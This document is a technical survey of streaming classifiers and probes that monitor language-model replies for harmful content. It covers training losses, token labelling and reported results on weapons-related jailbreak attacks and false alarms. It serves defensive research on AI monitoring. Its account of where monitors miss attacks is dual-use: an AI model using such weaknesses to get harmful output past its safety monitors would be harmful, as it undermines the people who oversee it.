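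In the same study, the methods ranked very differently on chemical weapons. The harmful examples came from attempts to get forbidden help, and one set of harmless examples consisted of ordinary chemistry questions from real chatbot users. With Llama-3.1-8B, the mean scored 30.6%, the attention-weighted average 52.3%, SWiM 63.9%, the softmax-weighted average 65.8% and the probe trained on the top eight windows 68.0%. Both classes share a subject, so an average over the whole text includes much that doesn't distinguish them. The exchanges about weapons were also much longer, averaging about 3,000 tokens against 300 for the high-stakes texts.

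Sometimes the choice of rule hardly matters. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, looked for chatbot replies that reinforce a user's distress without openly toxic language. They scored each token by how much probability the model gave to words from an emotion lexicon. The AUROC was 0.67 with the mean, 0.65 with a percentile, 0.64 with the minimum and 0.63 with the mean of the top scores. The minimum uses only the least suspicious token, yet it did almost as well as the mean. This suggests that the scores mostly rose and fell together across a whole reply. The scores were also weak predictors, and a better rule could not have made up for that.

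*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares two rules in a setting closer to misuse monitoring. Its linear EMA probe is trained with the mean and uses the maximum of an exponential moving average (EMA) only when deployed, so it differs from the ordinary mean probe mainly in how it combines scores. The EMA probe missed fewer short prompts asking for help with cyberattacks (11.4%, against 13.7% for the mean probe) but flagged more harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks (16.8%, against 11.4%). The researchers set a separate threshold for each probe, which may explain some of the difference. The pattern still fits the formulas, since one suspicious phrase can raise the maximum of the EMA much more than it raises the mean.

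## Training when only the whole exchange is labelled

Developers rarely know where in a training text the harm lies. When they have a language model write thousands of harmful and harmless exchanges, each exchange comes with only one label, and marking the harmful tokens would take a separate, expensive round of annotation. A streaming classifier therefore has to learn to score every token from labels that apply to whole exchanges.

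### What cross-entropy does to a harmless opening

The simplest method is to copy the exchange's label to every position and treat each prefix, the text up to that position, as a training example of its own. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The usual choice is the cross-entropy:

$$\ell(y,p) = -y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and *p* is the predicted probability of harm. For a harmful exchange, the loss is 0.11 if the prediction is 90% and 4.6 if it is 1%.

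Suppose that many training texts begin with the same harmless paragraph about chlorine, and that a share *q* of them later turn harmful. At the end of that paragraph the classifier has no information that separates these texts, so it must give them all the same probability. The average loss and its derivative are:

$$L(p) = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The derivative is zero only at *p* = *q*, so the classifier learns the probability that the text will turn harmful. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper, and *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) notes that such a loss rewards calibrated probabilities. If half of the texts turn harmful, the paragraph about chlorine scores 50%, a logit of 0. Cunningham and colleagues consider this a fault because the paragraph itself is harmless.

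Whether the 50% score is a fault depends on what the token score should mean. It is correct as a forecast of the finished reply, but a monitor meant to react once harm has begun should score this opening close to zero. In either case, an operator who stopped replies at 50% would come close to stopping every text with this opening, even though half of them are harmless.

Training on nine harmless texts for every harmful one would remove part of the problem, since the same opening would then score 10%, a logit of −2.2. Raising the threshold would work just as well, because the change in ratio lowers every logit of an ideal classifier by the same amount.

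Harmless openings cause more trouble when they are common among harmful texts. If 80% of the training texts that begin with a question about toxicity turn harmful, a streaming monitor learns to score each such opening at 80% and may cut off toxicologists at the first sentence. Most of the training signal can also come from harmless positions. In a 400-token reply whose harm begins at token 300, 299 of the 400 loss terms raise the scores of tokens that precede the harm.

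### Bags of unlabelled instances

Multiple-instance learning is the general theory of training on bags of instances when only the bags have labels. The standard assumption, as defined in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), is that a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative otherwise. For a safety monitor, the exchange is the bag and the token positions are the instances.

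The classifier scores each instance, a pooling function combines the scores, and training compares only the combined prediction with the label. Pooling functions are aggregation rules like those in the previous section, but in training they also determine which scores change. Training follows the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if a score changed slightly. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) points out that the maximum sends the whole gradient to the highest-scoring instance, while the mean divides it equally.

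Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, measured the consequences on sound recordings. They trained neural networks on about 50,000 ten-second clips labelled with the vehicle and warning sounds they contained, but not when those sounds occurred. They then tested how well the networks located the sounds, second by second, in 488 clips with marked times. In the table, precision is the share of detections that were correct and recall is the share of actual sounds that the network found.

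| Pooling function | Scores that training raises in a positive clip | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Only the highest | 49.0% | 27.7% |
| Mean | All, equally | 36.0% | 48.5% |
| Softmax-weighted average | All, the high ones most | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Linear softmax (each probability is its own weight) | Those above half the combined probability; it lowers the rest | 45.6% | 42.0% |
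| Attention-weighted average | All, in proportion to learned weights | 36.8% | 44.2% |

The maximum missed most of the sounds, since training on a clip with three car horns could stop once the network recognised one. The mean produced many false detections because it also raised the scores of silent moments. The softmax-weighted average behaved almost like the mean because it computed its weights from probabilities. These lie between 0 and 1, so at a temperature of 1 no moment could have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. If the same formula used logits, a score of 4 would get about 1,100 times the weight of a score of −3.

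With attention, training could lower a negative clip's combined score by shifting weight to low-scoring moments while leaving the high scores elsewhere unchanged. Wang and colleagues show a clip without any bus for which the network's overall prediction was correct, but its bus scores were high for about two seconds. A safety monitor with this fault would classify complete harmless texts correctly but stop some of them partway through streaming.

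A good result on bags is therefore weak evidence that the scores inside them are accurate. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) explains that a classifier can get a positive bag right by recognising a single easy instance, and training then does little to improve its scores for the others. In a harmful exchange, the easy instance may be the name of a toxin in the user's question, which appears long before any harmful content.

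Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, found a more extreme failure. They trained models to locate the first error in solutions to mathematics problems, using only the correctness of the final answer as the label. Each instance was a prefix of the solution, so the last one was the complete solution and its score was enough to classify the bag. With maximum pooling, the model soon gave scores near zero at every step except the last. Its ability to locate errors improved at first and then collapsed. A monitor with the same fault would pass a test on finished exchanges but never stop a reply partway through.

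To fix this, they used a softmax-weighted average of the probabilities. On 30,000 solutions from a human-annotated collection, half of them flawed, a temperature of 0.2 gave an average score of 64.3, where 100 would mean locating every first error and passing every correct solution. This was the best score among the pooling functions they tried, and it was close to that of a model trained on step labels. When they replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones labelled correct, the score fell only to 62.0. This is encouraging for monitor builders, whose harmless data may contain unnoticed harm.

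Jia and colleagues also prove that, at a low enough temperature, the true instance labels uniquely minimise the expected loss. The proof requires that no set of negative instances be arbitrarily more common in positive bags than in negative ones. If a harmless opening appears only in harmful training texts, the labels contain no evidence that it is harmless. A developer can prevent this by adding harmless counterparts to the harmful texts, as He and colleagues did for their chemistry data. They had a language model write a forbidden request and a legitimate question on a related topic for each combination of rule, persona and situation.

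The proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach that minimum. The bags in these experiments seldom had more than a few dozen instances, and Jia and colleagues say they do not know whether the method works with hundreds or thousands. An exchange usually contains that many tokens.

### A running maximum, introduced gradually

Sharma and colleagues trained their reply classifier with a loss at every prefix, so a classifier that raised its score only at the end would pay for all the earlier positions:

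$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(y, p_t)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ. It regularises training by limiting how closely the model fits the labels. The sum contains one cross-entropy term for each prefix.

One option for *p*ₜ is the probability at position *t* alone, σ(*z*ₜ), which leads to the 50% problem. The other is the cumulative maximum, the highest probability so far. It matches how the operator uses the classifier, because stopping at one token withholds everything after it.

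The effect is clearest when a high score comes before a low one. For example, logits of −3, 4 and −2 give probabilities of 4.7%, 98.2% and 11.9%. The cumulative maximum raises the third probability to 98.2%. If the text is harmful, the total cross-entropy falls from 5.19 to 3.08, because the classifier is no longer penalised for a low score after a correct detection. If the text is harmless, the total rises from 4.19 to 8.08, because the false alarm at the second position counts again at the third. A false alarm at token 50 of a harmless 400-token reply would count 351 times.

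This also lowers the scores of shared openings, though not to zero. Suppose a harmful and a harmless text share an opening of *n* tokens and then continue for *m* tokens each. Suppose also that the classifier recognises the harmful continuation perfectly and gives the harmless one no higher score than the opening. If *c* is the probability at the opening, the total loss is smallest at:

$$-n\ln c-(n+m)\ln(1-c) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c=\frac{n}{2n+m}$$

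If the opening is 100 tokens long and each continuation is 300, the opening scores 20% instead of 50%. The longer the harmless text after the opening, the more a high score at the opening adds to the training loss. But the cumulative maximum only reduces the problem, because the harmful text still contributes 100 loss terms that push the opening's score up.

Sharma and colleagues report that the cumulative maximum improved performance but could make training unstable. At each prefix, the gradient reaches only the position with the highest score so far, so most positions receive no correction. Early in training the scores are nearly random, and the highest-scoring position may be a comma or a common word. In a harmful text, training raises that position's score, which makes it likely to remain the maximum at the next update. In a harmless text, training lowers the score until another position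 has the maximum, and the gradient then moves to that position.

Their solution was to start with the separate probabilities and shift gradually to the maximum:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{j\le t}\sigma(z_j)$$

The weight ω rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training and then stays at 1. In the example above, the third probability is 11.9% at the start, 55.1% when ω is 0.5, and 98.2% in the last quarter. Every position therefore receives a gradient early on, and by the time training uses only the maximum, the highest score is more likely to be at a relevant position.

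The instability may depend on the kind of classifier, and the maximum is probably a riskier choice for linear probes than for fine-tuned language models. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* observes that in networks that pass information along a sequence, a gradient at one step also reaches the computations at other steps. This should apply to a fine-tuned language model, whose score at one token depends on its processing of the earlier ones. Training does not change the activations a linear probe takes as input, so a gradient at one position can only adjust the probe's weights to fit the activations at that position.

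### Weighting the loss by suspicion

For their probe, Cunningham and colleagues reduced the influence of harmless openings directly. They averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens (SWiM), calculated the cross-entropy at each position, and weighted the losses by a softmax of the averaged logits:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\ell\bigl(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\bigr), \qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j=M}^{T}e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}$$

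Here $\bar z_t$ is the window mean at position *t*, *M* is the window length and τ is the temperature, set to 1.

Suppose a text has three window means, −3, −2 and 4. The softmax gives them weights of 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%:

| Window mean | Weight | Loss if the text is harmful | Loss if the text is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0009 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.0025 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.9966 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
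| Plain average | | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Softmax-weighted | | 0.026 | 4.00 |

If the text is harmful, the weighted loss is close to zero, even though the classifier scored the first two positions as harmless. If the text is harmless, the single high score accounts for nearly all of the loss, much as a single flag would stop the reply when the classifier is in use. Cunningham and colleagues point out that weighting by the logit's absolute value would not work, because it would also penalise confident, correct low scores before the harm begins.

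The earlier example shows roughly how much this helps with shared openings. The opening again has 100 tokens and each continuation has 300. Suppose the window means are 4 in the harmful continuation and −4 in the harmless one. If training treats the weights as fixed numbers at each update, the upward and downward pushes on the opening's score cancel out at a logit of about −8. That is a probability of 0.03%, compared with 20% for the cumulative maximum and 50% for ordinary cross-entropy.

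This result depends on the classifier already recognising the harm. The weights always add up to 1, so a low score gets a small weight only if another position in the same text scores higher. If every logit in a harmful text is −3, the weights are equal and the loss is 3.05, the same as without weighting. At the start of training, the weighted loss therefore pushes up the scores of the harmless opening as strongly as the unweighted loss does.

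The length of the harmless opening also matters. With 1,000 opening tokens at −3 and ten harmful tokens at 4, the opening holds about 8% of the weight and contributes 0.25 of the total loss of 0.27. If the harmful tokens score only 2, the opening's share of the weight rises to 40%. A softmax-weighted average of the logits, which McKenzie and colleagues used, would give a loss of 0.03 for the first text at a temperature of 1. Weighting losses instead of logits therefore leaves more pressure on a long harmless opening.

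A builder must also decide whether the gradient should flow through the weights, because the weights depend on the scores. In the harmless version of the three-position text, training could then have the undesirable effect of raising the two low scores, since this would take weight away from the high one and slightly reduce the loss. Jia and colleagues found that blocking the gradient through the weights in their weighted average of probabilities raised their error-locating score from 62.5 to 64.3. They explain that the extra gradient reinforces early mistakes, since a position that happens to score high receives still more of the update. Their loss differs in form from the one used for the probe, so the gain may not carry over.

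Cunningham and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately. They trained linear probes on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, using about a quarter of their exchanges. They used probabilities from a fine-tuned classifier as labels, although yes-or-no labels worked about as well. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get forbidden help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, none of whom had contributed to the training data. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public chatbot dataset, then measured the share of attacks that obtained harmful content without being flagged.

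The probe with neither smoothing nor weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%. The combination also beat the cumulative maximum and its gradual version. A window of about 16 tokens worked best.

These results support the softmax-weighted loss for linear probes, but they don't show that Sharma and colleagues chose badly for fine-tuned language models, which may train better than probes do when the gradient comes from a single position. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, none of them adapted to the new probe. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate fine-tuned classifiers did.

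### The eight highest windows

He et al., including two developers of the softmax-weighted loss, focused on these false alarms. They argue that because a softmax lets a few high-scoring tokens determine the verdict, a probe can learn to react to the names of pathogens and toxins. The earlier training data already included many harmless scientific texts, so they looked for the cause in the loss.

Their replacement takes the average of the *K* highest window means, with *K* = 8 and windows of 16 tokens, and applies a single cross-entropy to the result:

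$$s=\frac{\bar z_{(1)}+\bar z_{(2)}+\dots+\bar z_{(K)}}{K}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{top}}=\ell\bigl(y,\sigma(s)\bigr)$$

Here $\bar z_{(1)}$ is the highest window mean in the text, $\bar z_{(2)}$ the second highest, and so on. In a harmful text, windows outside the top eight receive no gradient, so training does not push up the scores of a low-scoring opening. In a harmless text, training lowers the eight highest window means.

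He et al. argue that a harmful verdict now needs support from several windows. But the formula sets no minimum distance between the chosen windows, and neighbouring windows overlap so heavily that a single spike can raise all eight.

For longer bursts, the rule is only a little stricter than a maximum. If 16 consecutive tokens score 4 and the surrounding tokens score −4, the highest window mean is 4 and the average of the top eight is 3. Eight neighbouring windows cover just 23 tokens, so one suspicious sentence is enough for a high score. If windows could not overlap, eight would cover 128 tokens and this text would score −3. A high score would then require separate pieces of evidence, but the monitor would also miss a harmful passage of one sentence.

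The second part of the method is a variance penalty, which applies only to harmless texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}=\frac{\sum_t a_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t a_t}, \qquad a_t=\sigma(\bar z_t/2), \qquad \mu=\frac{\sum_t a_t\bar z_t}{\sum_t a_t}$$

The weight *a*ₜ is larger for suspicious windows, and μ is the weighted mean. The total loss includes the penalty multiplied by 0.01. For example, if a harmless text has 84 window means at −4 and 16 at −1, the top-eight loss is 0.31 and the penalty adds 0.02.

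The penalty discourages scores that stand out from the rest of a harmless text, wherever they occur, and is zero when every window has the same mean score. He and colleagues describe it as encouraging neighbouring positions to agree, but the formula doesn't include position, so shuffling the 100 window means would leave it unchanged. Applying it only to harmless texts makes sense, because the harmful passage in a harmful text ought to stand out.

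Tests of the method used three open models, each with about 8 or 9 billion parameters. One of the two biology test sets combined about 7,000 attacks with 11,000 harmless chatbot conversations, and the other was an in-house collection of biological conversations, some of which violated policy. The chemistry tests combined 895 attacks with harmless questions from seven public sources. The comparison methods were the mean, softmax-weighted and attention-weighted probes, the maximum of rolling attention-weighted means, SWiM with the softmax-weighted loss, and a fine-tuned language model.

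The table gives the average log-space AUROC in per cent, the measure that gives most weight to low false positive rates:

| Training loss | Biology: Llama-3.1-8B | Biology: Qwen3-8B | Biology: Gemma-2-9B | Chemistry: Llama-3.1-8B | Chemistry: Qwen3-8B | Chemistry: Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWiM, softmax-weighted | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| The same with variance penalty | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 | 79.3 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
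| Top eight windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Top eight with variance penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

On biology, the top-eight loss produces most of the improvement, and the penalty adds 2 to 3 points. On chemistry, the penalty adds 0.5 to 0.7 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. Applying the penalty to harmful texts as well removed those gains, and two of the three models then did worse than with no penalty.

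The large gains on biology come mainly from the in-house collection. On the test set of attacks and ordinary conversations, the full method beat SWiM by 7.4 points with Qwen and 1.1 with Gemma. The averages imply that its lead on the in-house conversations was about 32 points with Qwen and 27 with Gemma. SWiM did poorly there, and with Gemma a plain softmax-weighted probe came within a point of the new method (73.1% against 74.0%). Outside researchers would need a comparable public test set to check how general this advantage is.

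He and colleagues also report a 35.55% improvement in the true positive rate per exchange at a false positive rate of 1%. This is probably a gain in percentage points, although they describe it as relative to the streaming baselines, which suggests a proportional gain. The paper's introduction reports it alongside a 16.80% increase in log-space AUROC, which is in percentage points because it is the difference between 82.15% and 65.35%. From a starting rate of 50%, a gain of 35.55 points would give a true positive rate of about 86%, while a proportional gain of 35.55% would give about 68%.

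A test with sensitive words checks the claimed mechanism more directly. A language model placed about 64 terms associated with biological weapons in innocent requests, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, and 448 clearly harmless prompts remained after screening. Every probe and the fine-tuned language model did worse on this test than on the ordinary biology tests. The new method beat SWiM by only 1.5 points of AUROC with Llama and 2.7 with Qwen. It still flagged players who asked for advice on a video game about spreading a disease. The method seems to reduce the reaction to sensitive words but not remove it.

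It is therefore unclear why the top-eight loss works so well. Unlike SWiM's loss, it averages several windows and uses a single loss instead of many weighted ones. Performance improved when *K* rose from 4 to 8 and fell at 16, which suggests that the number of windows matters somewhat. Training with *K* = 1 and otherwise identical settings would separate the effects of the two changes, as would training with windows that cannot overlap.

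The new method also did worse in some comparisons. On the attacks and ordinary conversations, it scored 95.2% with Gemma, against 97.2% for the maximum of rolling attention-weighted means. With Llama, the attention-weighted probe did better on two of the chemistry sources, though one of them had only 50 texts. On the general high-stakes texts, where the attention-weighted average had also done better, the fine-tuned Llama classifier scored 74.0% against the new method's 66.5%. On biology the two were about equal (82.4% against 82.2%), which is a good result for the new probe because it has only 262,000 parameters, while fine-tuning added about 90 million.

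*Safe responses matter* (2026) presents a monitor for models that handle images as well as text. Like the method of He and colleagues, it treats a reply as a bag, and it calls the reply harmful when enough of its instances show harmful signals. But its loss includes a term that concentrates the attention weights on a few instances, whereas He and colleagues wanted to spread the evidence out. The two methods have not been compared on the same test data, so it remains unclear which works better.

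Another approach turns the exchange-level label into approximate token labels. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a rule based on features, which are recurring patterns that a separate network extracts from a model's activations. The rule labels a token unsafe if the whole text is unsafe and at least one feature from a chosen list is active at that token. This prevents false alarms in safe texts, but a feature can still flag a harmless word in an unsafe text. Repeatedly retraining a classifier on its own guesses is also risky. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* warns that the only certain instance labels are negative, because they all come from negative bags, and that training guided only by those labels can degenerate.

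## Training with labels for tokens, or with forecasts of what comes next

A developer can label individual tokens rather than giving the whole exchange one label, which trains the classifier to detect harm already in the text. The developer can instead label each unfinished text with an estimate of how likely it is to become harmful, which trains the classifier to forecast harm.

### How developers make token labels

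Marking tokens by hand is slow, so the larger collections rely on automatic rules. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one, FineHarm, which contains about 29,000 prompts with replies. Li and colleagues started from an existing collection of labelled replies and added harmful ones written by a Llama model without safety training. A language model then split every reply into sentences and labelled each sentence. Li and colleagues kept only the harmful replies with at least one harmful sentence and the harmless replies with none. In the harmful sentences, they labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and function words as harmless.

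This rule is crude. In "Follow the woman from the station", it would label "follow", "woman" and "station" as harmful and the other words as harmless, although "station" is no more dangerous than "from". Li and colleagues also tried two other methods. The first labelled a word harmful if a model without safety training gave it a much higher probability than a safety-trained model did. The second used GPT-4o-mini to delete words from a harmful reply to make it harmless, and labelled the deleted words harmful. After inspecting samples by hand, they judged neither method reliable. Monitors trained on the grammatical rule's labels also classified whole replies better than monitors trained on the other two kinds, but the paper gives no error rate for the token labels themselves.

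Li and colleagues collected 29,564 harmless replies and kept 16,245 after filtering, which gives some idea of how noisy the labels were. If the filter accounts for the whole drop, the language model found a harmful sentence in 45% of the replies originally labelled harmless. Its instructions were to mark "sensitive" sentences as well as harmful ones, which may explain many of these disagreements. Dropping the disputed replies makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes many harmless replies about dangerous subjects. The test set comes from the same filtered collection, so it contains few of the cases most likely to cause false alarms.

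Another approach starts with copied labels and corrects them during training. Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, trained a small neural network on the guarded model's last-layer activations. Each token starts with the label of the whole prompt or reply. For each class, the training program keeps a prototype, a running average of the activations of the tokens that the classifier assigns to that class most confidently. It compares every token with the two prototypes to get a harm score *s* between 0 and 1, then moves the token's label towards that score:

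$$Y_{\text{new}} = \kappa\,Y_{\text{old}} + (1-\kappa)\,s$$

The weight κ on the old label falls from 0.98 to 0.5 over training. If the word "are" in a harmful reply had a label of 1 and a score of 0.2, an update would lower the label to 0.984 at the start of training and to 0.6 at the end. Early updates need to be small because the prototypes depend on the classifier's own predictions, which are unreliable at first.

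To test the result, two people labelled 2,694 tokens from 30 prompts and their replies. ShieldHead classified 78.0% of the tokens correctly, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 84.7%. Most of the tokens were unsafe, so a classifier that called every token unsafe would already have an accuracy of 64.8% and an F1 score of 78.6%. The sample is also small in effect, because tokens in the same reply are far from independent.

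Xuan and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to label individual words. It was 68.0% accurate, compared with 78.9% for ShieldHead. This fits Li and colleagues' experience with GPT-4o-mini, and suggests that developers should check a language model's word labels before training on them.

### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues used FineHarm to train the Streaming Content Monitor, in versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. One part of the monitor scores every token. During training, a second part judges the complete reply from its last token. The loss combines both:

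$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hol}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}=-\ln\bigl(1-c_{\text{hol}}+c_{\text{hol}}\max_t c_t\bigr)$$

The first two terms are cross-entropies for the token labels and the reply label. In the third, *c*ₜ is the predicted probability that token *t* is harmful, and *c*ₕₒₗ is the predicted probability that the whole reply is harmful. The constants α and β set the relative weights of the terms.

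The third term penalises the monitor for giving a whole reply a high probability of harm while giving every token a low one. If the reply gets 0.9 but no token gets more than 0.2, the term is 1.27. If one token reaches 0.9, the term falls to 0.09. The opposite contradiction is almost unpenalised, as the term is only 0.01 when the reply gets 0.1 and a token gets 0.9. Li and colleagues also wanted the monitor to find no harmful tokens in harmless replies, but it has to learn that mostly from the token labels.

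Results from removing the third term fit this reading. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share of harmful replies caught fell from 97.2% to 92.4%, while precision rose from 97.1% to 99.0%. Token labels also helped, as the monitor raised frequent false alarms when Li and colleagues removed the token term by setting α to 0.

In use, the monitor stops a reply once *k* tokens have scored above a threshold, which is the count of hits described earlier. This suits FineHarm because its harmful sentences alternate between nouns or verbs labelled harmful and function words labelled harmless, so a rule that required several hits in a row would often fail. As *k* rises from 1 to 10, precision increases from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. The main results use *k* = 4.

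Li and colleagues report a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies) of 95.6% for the smallest version, 97.9% for the middle one and 97.5% for the largest. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on complete replies only. It scored 92.8% on complete replies but 78.6% when it had to judge every prefix, and in that setting it flagged 37% of harmless replies. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because this baseline did best with a threshold of 0.9 and *k* = 10, the strictest values that Li and colleagues tried, and an even stricter rule might have done better.

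### What the average of 18% hides

The paper's main result is a macro F1 above 95%, with the monitor processing an average of only 18% of the tokens in the harmful replies it stops. The monitor has to process every token of a harmless reply before it can pass it, and harmless replies determine half of the macro F1.

The 18% average also combines very different cases. About half of the harmful replies were stopped within their first 10% and slightly more than 80% within their first 30%, but some were stopped only at the end. If the stops were spread evenly within the first 10% and within the next 20%, a mean of 18% implies that the remaining fifth came almost halfway through the reply on average.

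Harmful replies in FineHarm average about 416 words, so a stop at 18% of a typical one comes after about 75 words. Whether that is early depends on where the harm begins. If the first sentence is dangerous, the user has already seen several sentences of harmful advice. If the reply opens with a long disclaimer, the stop may come before any harm. Li and colleagues give stopping points as a share of the reply's length, which doesn't distinguish these cases.

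Harmless replies in FineHarm average about 216 words, roughly half the length of harmful ones, which may also make the test easier. The number of hits grows with length, so part of the monitor's success could come from length alone. Testing on harmful and harmless replies of equal length would settle this.

The largest version also flagged 2.3% of harmless replies. If one reply in 1,000 were harmful, as in the example at the start, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. An operator would need a much stricter threshold, and the paper doesn't report how many harmful replies the monitor would catch at that threshold.

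### Severity levels and two tokens in a row

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Alibaba's monitor, labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines content as controversial if its harm depends on context or if different applications would reasonably disagree about whether it is safe. Operators can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

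According to the report, Alibaba's developers split the training data in half to find controversial examples for the version that judges complete texts. They trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the developers marked a text as controversial if the two models disagreed. The report is inconsistent about which mixture makes a model stricter. According to one passage, extra safe examples make a model more permissive, as expected from the argument about training ratios in the previous section, but according to another, they make it stricter.

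In *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), the monitor flags a reply when it predicts an unsafe level at two tokens in a row. Its labels treat everything after the first harmful token as harmful, so function words don't interrupt a run of unsafe predictions as they would with FineHarm's labels. But one alarming word may consist of two tokens, so the second prediction only weakly confirms the first.

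In Kavumba and colleagues' comparison, the better mode for prompts depended on the collection. The 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 85.7% in strict mode and 75.5% in loose mode on one collection, but 74.0% in strict mode and 80.3% in loose mode on another. The collections differ in what they count as unsafe, so neither mode is more accurate in general. On replies, the modes hardly differed, with averages of 80.4% and 80.2% over six collections. The version that waits for the complete reply scored 83.6% in strict mode, about three points higher than the streaming version.

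### Forecasts from sampled continuations

Kavumba and colleagues object that detectors of this kind react only after a reply has become unsafe. For example, when a reply has only introduced instructions for a bomb, it contains no instructions yet, but most of its likely continuations do. They train their monitor, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the continuations will be.

To make a training target for an unfinished reply, they have language models continue it *M* times. A judge gives each completed reply a harm score between 0 and 1, and the target is the average:

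$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{O}\bigl(x,\;y_{\le t},\;\tilde y^{(m)}\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the user's prompt, *y*≤ₜ is the reply so far, *ỹ*⁽ᵐ⁾ is the *m*th continuation, and 𝒪 is the judge. StreamGuard's training used 16 continuations, four from each of two Llama and two Qwen models, and another version of Qwen3Guard as the judge. At the last position of a reply, the target is the label of the complete reply.

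Suppose a reply so far contains only a harmless paragraph about locks, and 3 of 10 sampled continuations explain how to break into a house. If the judge scores those three 1 and the others 0, the target is the average score, 0.3, which is a logit of −0.85. A detector of present harm would get a target of 0. Copying the original reply's label would give a target of 1 or 0, depending on how that reply ended.

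Kavumba and colleagues criticise copied labels for marking harmless openings as unsafe. But with enough examples of the same opening, cross-entropy training on copied labels also teaches the monitor to predict a probability, as the chlorine example showed. Sampling makes the target less noisy. If the true risk is 30%, a single copied label has a standard deviation of 0.46, while an average over 16 continuations has one of 0.11. Sampling also makes the target independent of how many harmful texts the developer put in the training set. However, the target then depends on which models write the continuations, and the guarded model may behave differently.

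StreamGuard has a default threshold of 0.5 and, like Qwen3Guard-Stream, needs two consecutive predictions above it. With a well-calibrated score of 0.3, the paragraph about locks would therefore continue. Kavumba and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the judge's scores into a target, with large effects. In the table, "on time" means that the monitor fired before the end of the first unsafe sentence, in a collection of 813 unsafe replies. The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies flagged in a separate collection whose wording resembles that of unsafe requests.

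| Training target | Target if 3 of 10 continuations are harmful | On time | Late | Missed | False positive rate per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Mean | 0.3 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Median | 0 | 90.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Minimum | 0 | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Training on the maximum makes the monitor flag text more readily, because one harmful continuation is enough to set the target to 1. If only 5% of a prefix's continuations are harmful, a sample of 16 still contains at least one harmful continuation 56% of the time. The minimum is close to a label for present harm, since a text that already contains harm stays harmful however it continues, though one lenient verdict from the judge lowers it. Even so, the difference between the mean and the minimum is probably the best evidence for forecasting in this group of papers,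 because the model and the test are the same. With the mean, the share of stops that were on time was ten percentage points higher, and the false positive rate was only 0.4 points higher.

The comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream is less informative about forecasting. In strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% of the unsafe replies on time and missed 7.9%, while StreamGuard flagged 92.6% on time and missed 4.9%. Among the replies each monitor flagged, about 97% of StreamGuard's flags and 98% of Qwen3Guard-Stream's were on time. StreamGuard's advantage therefore came from missing fewer replies rather than from flagging them sooner. The two systems also differ in their underlying models and training data.

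The test offers few chances for early warning, because the first sentence was already unsafe in 91% of the replies. A dataset of replies that become harmful after several harmless paragraphs would be a harder and more useful test of forecasting.

StreamGuard's results also depend on which models write the continuations. It flagged 93.8% of the unsafe replies on time when one Llama model wrote them all, and 85.9% when one Qwen model did. The Llama version also flagged slightly more harmless replies (5.2% against 4.4%). A developer should therefore have the guarded model write some of the continuations, or at least use models that refuse about as often.

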